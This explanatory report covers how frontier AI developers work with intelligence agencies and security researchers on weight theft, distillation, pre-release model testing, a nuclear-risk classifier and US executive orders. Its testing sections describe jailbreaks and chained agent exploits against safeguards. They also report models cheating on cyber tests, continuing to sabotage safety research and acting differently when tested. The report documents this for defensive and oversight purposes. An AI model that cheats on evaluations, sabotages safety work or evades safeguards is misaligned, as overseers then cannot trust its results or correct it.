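# How security experts and frontier AI developers work together: models, precedents and obstacles

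## Who are the security communities, and why do AI developers need them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Foreign intelligence services want to steal these models, and some of the models can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Developers are therefore in regular contact with two security communities. Cybersecurity practitioners are the researchers, security vendors and company defenders who study attacks on computer systems and repair the damage. National-security bodies are the state's intelligence, defence and nuclear agencies. These experts help guard developers' systems, test models before release, and exchange reports of attacks with developers. They sometimes get a powerful model before the public does, so that they can fix software flaws before attackers exploit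 them. Most of the public record of this work is American and dates from 2026.

### What each side knows

A developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A thief could also remove its safeguards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Engineers' knowledge of how to train such a model cheaply and well is harder to protect. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, observe that insights into training exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak when somebody glances at a screen. RAND estimates that such insights roughly triple effective computing power each year.

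Developers also have records of how people use and misuse their models, and agencies cannot easily get those records themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported large-scale copying of their models' abilities by Chinese firms before the White House made the same accusation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The US government has limited knowledge of frontier AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Washington understood many earlier technologies because it funded and helped to develop them, whereas private companies hold critical information about frontier AI. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that "access" could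 mean several things, from using a model through the company's service to running a copy inside a government network. Some agencies have had more access than others. In April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company held back from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks, did not have it. The NSA's British counterparts said that they had access through the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

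In return, the agencies can offer mainly threat intelligence, which is information on who is attacking, how and with what aims. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it may learn of an operation before the intruder has touched the target's network. Much of this material is classified, meaning that the government has marked it at a level such as "secret" or "top secret" because its disclosure would harm national security, and limits who may see it. A security clearance, granted after a background investigation, lets a person see information up to a given level if their work requires it. Without one, a company's head of security ordinarily cannot read a secret report, even one about an attack on that company. Even people with clearances may not see everything relevant, since agencies hold back some reports that could reveal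 their sources or methods. CSET suggests that the agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running highly secure facilities.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, knows which facts would help somebody build a nuclear bomb. The law keeps many of those facts secret, so an AI company cannot simply look up what a dangerous answer from its chatbot would contain.

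The NSA has had an office for AI security since 2023. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, set it up after an NSA study named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national-security challenge, SecurityWeek reported. The office is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The NSA says its task is to protect AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers corrupted training data and misbehaviour as well as theft. But the centre's stated mission is the safe use of AI in national-security systems and by defence contractors, so a company that trains models for the general public fits it only partly.

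Practitioners have direct experience of attacks and repairs. A security vendor sees intrusions at many customers and can compare them. One vendor, CrowdStrike, found that China-related activity rose by 150% in 2024, and The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites this figure to show how fast the threat is growing. Practitioners also know how long a repair takes and what breaks when a hospital or bank installs it. Some specialise in red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system or draw harmful behaviour from it so that its makers can fix the faults. But they don't have access to the model unless a developer grants it. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a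 select group of industry partners access to Mythos.

Developers can gain some of this expertise by hiring. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former officer brings an intelligence officer's ways of thinking and a sense of how spies recruit, but no longer sees daily secret reports and must still keep old secrets.

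### Two jobs

Cooperation between these groups serves two purposes. One is to protect the developer's weights, research and staff, and the service through which customers reach its models. The other is to anticipate the harm users could do with a model, such as breaking into a water company's network or making progress toward building a weapon. The two purposes call for different people, since an officer who is good at spotting a planted employee doesn't need to know anything about uranium. They can also conflict, because giving another outside tester access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity for somebody to copy it.

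Distillation by competitors is a clear case where AI developers need protection. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. The technique is ordinary and useful; the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to pass reasoning abilities from its own large R1 model to smaller ones. But a company can also send a rival's model a vast number of questions and train on the answers, which copies some of the model's abilities without stealing its weights. The main official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

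According to the agencies, the firms spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company would see the whole campaign. They also used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies therefore advise American companies to watch for new accounts that run at full capacity from the start, to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the copies are less useful, and to compare records with one another and with the cloud platforms.

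Here the agencies contributed an overview across companies and a judgement about Beijing, while the developers and their cloud partners held the evidence of what happened on each service. The advisory is inaccurate in places. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic only released that model in September. The broad accusation does not depend on such details, particularly as OpenAI and Anthropic had made it first.

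The best-documented case of security experts helping a developer anticipate misuse is nuclear. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it could help people build a nuclear weapon. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before. After a year of these tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation is becoming dangerous. Anthropic needed such a list because, as Axios explained in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask much the same questions.

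Anthropic and the NNSA, with the Energy Department's laboratories, then turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. To test it without giving the government real users' conversations, they used more than 300 invented prompts, and NNSA staff confirmed whether the classifier had judged each one correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic. That figure is hard to apply to live use because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear matters is a student, an engineer or merely curious, so even a low error rate on harmless conversations could produce more false alarms than true ones. Neither party could have built the tool alone, since Anthropic did not know the indicators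 and the NNSA had neither the model nor its traffic.

### From August 2024 to December 2026

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first government testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic disclosed the NNSA's tests that November. The Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, and Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in August. Project Glasswing and a White House memo on distillation followed in April 2026. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary access to models before release, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation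 and Security* (2026). He signed a national-security memorandum on AI on 5 June. The three agencies issued their advisory on distillation on 8 September. At the start of December, the NSA called for an immediate change of encryption methods, and on 8 December it issued a public statement on its work with the developers.

### Why developers may be unable to protect themselves alone

In that December statement, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Bengio and colleagues doubt that a private company can hold off such an opponent alone, because it may lack the resources or the information, such as classified threat intelligence, to build adequate protection. A leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which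 makes it a target for everyone from amateur hackers to states. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research cited in their review indicates that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly soon, but securing buildings and the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

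The two shortages have different causes. The largest developers can afford guards and better hardware, but they have too little incentive to buy enough, because a company weighs its own losses and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for public investment in measures that no single company could justify commercially. Developers can't buy secret intelligence, so they depend on the state's willingness to share it. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research helped rank the field's needs for the paper. They put a national policy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance and the sharing of information about threats and incidents second. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose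 that the recommendations could enlarge its market.

However, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unreported, because a competent intelligence service does not announce a success, and a victim may not notice the loss or may prefer to keep quiet. The publicly known breaches involved research. Intruders got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and exposed design details, and prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Both cases fit RAND's view that know-how is harder to guard than weights. So the case for outside help rests mostly on what state attackers have done to other targets, including Microsoft and the US State Department, and on what they would gain from attacking an AI company.

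It is less clear whether the agencies are ready to help. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In December the *New York Times* reported that the administration had disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce strike force against technology theft, even as spying on AI companies grew. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation, which also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat.

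The US government's offer to AI developers is broad on paper. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, security research that companies cannot do alone, better protection for data centres, and technical support similar to what defence contractors already get. The deadline was in early October. The memorandum requires the agencies to seek partnerships but does not require developers to accept them.

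## What help do developers need to keep state attackers out?

How much outside help a developer needs depends on which attackers it hopes to stop. The usual terms for describing attackers come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each was for attackers of different strength.

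### Five classes of attack, five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs who try the same attack on everyone. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and a company's own disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups, which the top countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The classes describe operations rather than countries, so a developer that can withstand a state's routine hacking might still lose its model weights if that state made stealing them a top priority.

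Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. The top three levels differ mainly in how people and programs access the weights.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should stop | Crime syndicates and insiders | Most routine operations by leading states | Most top-priority operations by those states |
| Access to weights | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through special hardware, with a physical cap on how fast data can leave | On a network with no outside connection, except when serving customers |
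| People | Insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who enters; personal protection for key staff |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Estimated time to reach | About 1 year | 2–3 years | At least 5 years, with government support |

Gekker and colleagues estimated the times, and the rest comes from RAND. A company aiming for SL3 can rely on well-made software to enforce its rules. At SL4 it has to assume that the attacker has many zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so the most important limits must be physical. SL5 adds isolation and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national-security agencies to get there.

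The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on how to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed guesses about what would work.

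### How far developers say they have got

In May 2025 Anthropic raised its defences for Claude Opus 4 to ASL-3, a standard meant to keep out sophisticated non-state attackers, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own scale of "AI safety levels", not RAND's, though the attackers it targets overlap with OC3. A longer Anthropic report lists the new measures, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and control over the software on staff computers. By 2026 Anthropic's policy also covered insiders. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the company advised the whole industry to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and named SL4.

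Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, that it hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal model weights, but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, though without the same level of physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of more ordinary improvements by July 2027.

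Less is public about Anthropic's rivals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for very dangerous models. Both companies may have changed their plans since. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year, which also suggests that many had not reached it by early 2026. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because a company that published its defences in full would help attackers.

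### One theft, three routes

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of an unreleased model, the kind whose theft most worries The Cipher Brief's contributors. The service is patient, has a large budget, and can try several routes at once.

A state attacker might start by bribing or extorting an employee, or by getting its own candidate hired. A company can do a good deal about this alone. It can let very few people near the weights, make them work through software that runs the model without giving them a copy, and require a second person's approval for anything risky. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies and government specialists. It would sort every job into five tiers and have every employee fill in a private version of the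 form that applicants for American security clearances complete. For the top two tiers, investigators would interview the employee and people who know them. Staff from the third tier upward would report foreign contacts, and nobody would work alone in the most secure rooms.

But an employer can consult only the records the law lets it see. It cannot check whether a name appears in intercepted messages or an allied intelligence service's files, which may hold the only trace of a carefully prepared recruit. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it would be enough.

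If an intelligence service can't get in through a developer's staff, it might try a supplier. A data centre depends on chips, servers, cooling equipment, software libraries and the firms that maintain them, any of which an attacker could tamper with. The developer can keep an inventory, hold suppliers to its own standards and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. It can also chain encryption devices from two different makers, so that one rigged device does not expose its traffic. It can ask chipmakers for better security features, but it has to ask years ahead, before they settle the design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to shield their memory, and that chipmakers' commercial security promises do not cover physical attacks.

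Intelligence agencies can sometimes discover that a foreign intelligence service controls a supplier, which an ordinary audit would probably miss. According to IFP, the US government also has techniques for making hardware resist tampering, and has declined to share some of them in the past.

The service could also break in over the network using a zero-day. RAND notes that this may cost a state little, since it has already paid for its tools and uses them against many targets. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so the company can slow theft by physically limiting the rate of outgoing traffic. At one megabyte a second, an intruder would need about 23 days of continuous copying to remove two terabytes, which gives the security team that long to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they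 would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

A company can even disconnect the servers entirely. But it cannot easily learn which unknown flaws an adversary has collected or get early warning of an operation, so it depends on government agencies for both.

### What the June memorandum offers

Most of NSPM-11 concerns the government's own use of AI. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum reflected a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting AI too slowly. One paragraph, section 4(c), covers protecting developers and lists six kinds of help that partnerships "may include".

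Developers first need threat intelligence. The most useful warning would be specific, for example that a foreign intelligence service is courting a particular engineer or supplier, but someone at the company must be cleared to read it. IFP therefore wants the government to speed up security clearances for key staff.

"Joint AI red-team exercises" could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities, or attacking its developer to test the company's defences. IFP proposes quarterly company-wide attack exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would use zero-days, physical intrusion and an insider's login. It argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques, so developers cannot readily buy this kind of test.

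On personnel vetting, the memorandum offers only assistance, so the company would still decide whom to hire. It does not specify which records the agencies would check. IFP thinks wider screening might require changes to employment law and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

The joint research is meant for problems that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". One candidate is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the processor that is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step for protecting weights. Another is reliably detecting training data that an adversary has poisoned, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as an open research problem, so an agency may not have a solution either.

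The offer to protect data centres covers "our Nation's data centers", not only those of AI developers. IFP has a more detailed plan that starts with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that run models without training them. Full-scale sites would come next, which the government would own and which would cost tens of billions of dollars. NSPM-11 provides no money and depends on what Congress appropriates.

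The last kind of help is technical support like that which defence contractors receive. It may be the quickest to deliver, because the NSA already gives contractors free services such as blocking connections to known malicious sites and scanning for exposed weaknesses. It would also bring developers into closer contact with the NSA's AI security centre, whose mission only partly covers them.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The clearest public sign of action since then is the NSA's statement of 8 December. Lotz reported that the agency said it was working with the labs to "collectively defend against that threat while simultaneously advancing research". In the passages journalists quoted, the agency named no company and described no specific service, so outsiders cannot tell which of the six items has begun.

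The NSA also had another reason to speak. Its statement appeared to respond to news stories about cryptography, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). The stories said that the labs had paused cryptography research under NSA pressure, and that the agency was considering a rule requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work in the field. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause. A statement that responds to an accusation is weak evidence of how much protection the agency provides.

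### The proposed sprint to SL5

IFP wants the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year national effort on hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint security operations. The aim is to have the tools for SL5 ready in case a model turns out to need them. IFP argues that companies alone would spend too little. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer.

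Thiergart and colleagues similarly want developers, from 2028 or 2029, to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years, which means 2031 or later if counted from early 2026. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models most worth stealing will exist before any SL5 data centre does. Warnings and attack exercises are the government help most likely to arrive in time, because they need no construction.

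The 2026 ranking of priorities by Gekker and colleagues gives some idea of how specialists weigh these options. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a first list of 60 projects. They then held a workshop where 14 people, half of them from industry, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing projects in each area. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing average importance by average effort, then dividing the result by one more than the number of existing projects.

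Before averaging, they converted the importance scores so that a 5 counted as 100 points, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as minus 10. This gives great weight to people who score a project a 5. If all ten members of a group give a project a 4, it averages 10 points, but if three of them give it a 5 instead, the average rises to 37.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
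| National policy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government threat intelligence for developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Public–private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Government-backed background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Deterrence and threat intelligence scored almost the same on importance, but the experts disagreed much more about deterrence. A threat of sanctions might work even where defences fail. However, the US government can usually identify an attacker but finds it harder to prove the case in public, which weakens deterrence. Government help generally scored high on importance but low on cost-effectiveness, because it is difficult to organise. A website of good advice scored highest on cost-effectiveness, although hardly any of the experts thought it vital.

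With so few scorers, the order within the top group means little. The ranking also isn't independent support for RAND's framework or the SL5 sprint, because Sella Nevo is the first author of the 2024 study, wrote the sprint proposal and is a senior author of the ranking. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on both studies.

### What the help could cost

The most immediate drawback is slower research. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. Large transfers between sites would travel on encrypted drives, which they concede might rule out training one model across several data centres. To limit the slowdown, they would let experiments run more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Anthropic built its prototype largely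 to measure the lost productivity. In May 2026 it delayed that project in favour of ordinary hardening, which it expected to do more for safety in the near term. A company that accepts the strictest limits alone also risks falling behind its competitors, so IFP leaves open the possibility of the government one day requiring or rewarding such limits.

Vetting would affect foreign staff most. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, so requiring one for AI work on cryptography would exclude most foreign researchers, however loyal. Vetting does address a real threat. Nextgov reported that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. But citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty, and intelligence services can bribe or blackmail citizens too. Requiring government vetting only for the few people with direct access to the weights would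 exclude fewer foreign researchers, but it would do little to protect knowledge of how to train the model, which many more employees need for their work.

A developer that relies on the US government for help also depends on its politics. NSPM-11 gives companies no enforceable right to help, and a later president could revoke it, just as Trump used it to revoke the previous administration's AI memorandum of October 2024. According to Gekker and colleagues, that memorandum had also made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence. The NSA's double role is another difficulty. By testing a company's defences, the agency learns where they are weak, and it also spies on foreign targets, so foreign customers may object. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services mount operations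 on their own soil.

The agencies also have trouble keeping intruders out of their own systems. In November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had breached an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies' classified networks have much stronger protection, so this breach does not show that they are open to attack. However, RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. In 2015 the US government also disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office.

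Government files on AI researchers, or reports on the weak points of a lab's defences, would be similarly attractive to attackers. Agencies can reduce the risk by testing a company's defences on its premises and leaving the detailed findings there. The risk from vetting is harder to reduce because the government has to keep files on people, and a government-owned data centre would give the state the model weights themselves. Threat intelligence carries the least risk of this kind, since an agency can warn a developer without holding much information about it.

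## How do government experts test models before release?

Protecting a model from theft doesn't prevent its ordinary users from misusing it. To learn before release how a model might be misused, developers give it to government testers, chiefly CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. The testers measure what the model can do without restrictions, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. They also try to get past its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop users from getting such help.

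### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release and do research with the companies.

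Developers often give government testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. The government wants to know what the model can do without safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove them and a clever user may get around them. The drawback is that testers then have a more dangerous version of the model than customers do.

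The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where experts can ask secret questions and compare the answers with secret facts. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that CAISI convenes.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the figure down by company or say what the evaluations found, and the same model may have been evaluated several times. The public may not learn much more, since the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd cites reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

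UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, and by the end of that year the two had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. UK AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did.

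A developer can also release a model without first submitting it to UK AISI, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this had never happened before and that only American vetting organisations had received the model. UK AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time. Anthropic was then offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. UK AISI had Mythos 5.1 by the autumn, when it included the model in a study.

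### What the tests have found and changed

The best-described American finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and it attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

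CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. But its team, which included experts in conventional software security and in AI agents, combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A reviewer who knew only conventional software might well have stopped at the initial conclusion. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Customers already had the product by then, so this was not a success for testing before release.

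UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some restrictions removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again.

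UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made changes to its software, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

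That is reassuring only as long as OpenAI acts on the warnings. Despite the improvement, jailbreaks remained a problem for the industry. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic gave British and American testers similar inside information, including its classifiers' scores, which showed how suspicious each attempt had looked. Anthropic found that the scores helped the testers refine their attacks, and that long collaborations turned up more complex faults than single evaluations did. It was in daily contact with the testers at critical phases. Most of the details about all this work come from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that improvements followed, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

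UK AISI has published more about what models can do. In spring 2026 it found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In July UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

Such measurements can understate or overstate a model's abilities. UK AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes which tasks it can solve. A test with a low limit can therefore miss a real ability. A high score can also mislead if the model found a shortcut. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had analysed for cheating in cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat.

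Testers also examine whether a model would work against the people using it. In UK AISI's tests of whether models would undermine safety research, Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The institute warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Testing for secrets the developer may not see

Nuclear weapons pose a harder problem, because Anthropic needs to know whether Claude reveals information that the company itself isn't allowed to see. Government experts can test the model in a classified setting, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did. But a safeguard has to run every day on Anthropic's own servers, so the classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025 had to work without classified information.

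The NNSA wrote the list of indicators the classifier relies on, and kept it at a classification level that let the agency share it with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore received a description of suspicious conversations without the classified knowledge behind it.

Anthropic did not share its users' conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It invented test prompts modelled on examples from the NNSA. After the NNSA checked the results, Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test. Anthropic found the differences between a security agency and a private company harder to overcome than the technical problems.

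In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, because all of the classifier's errors were concerning prompts it missed. A set of 300 prompts, the minimum FedScoop reported, would contain about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about one time in five, so the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter on a service with millions of users.

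The classifier raised some false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though their prompts were deliberately concerning. Anthropic applied the classifier to only part of Claude's traffic and gave no error rate for live use.

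Neither partner can easily tell what the indicators leave out. Anthropic would need the secret facts to judge whether the list is complete, and the NNSA does not see what real users ask. If a would-be bomb-maker asked about the subject in a way nobody at the NNSA had thought of, both might miss it. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

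### The procedure under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 created a separate procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking. Section 3 of the order, in the text that the White House published, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set it up, in consultation with NIST and others. It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
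2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The terms must protect the company's intellectual property and guard against leaks, including by insiders.
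4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure and develop secure uses of the model.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November, the government could have it from 1 September. Thirty days is the maximum, so the developer could offer less. Section 3 sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's.

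Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot easily train a model to score well or badly on it. But the developer may not learn why its model met the threshold, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Section 3 does not let the government stop a release, and it rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. A company may still find it hard to refuse to take part.

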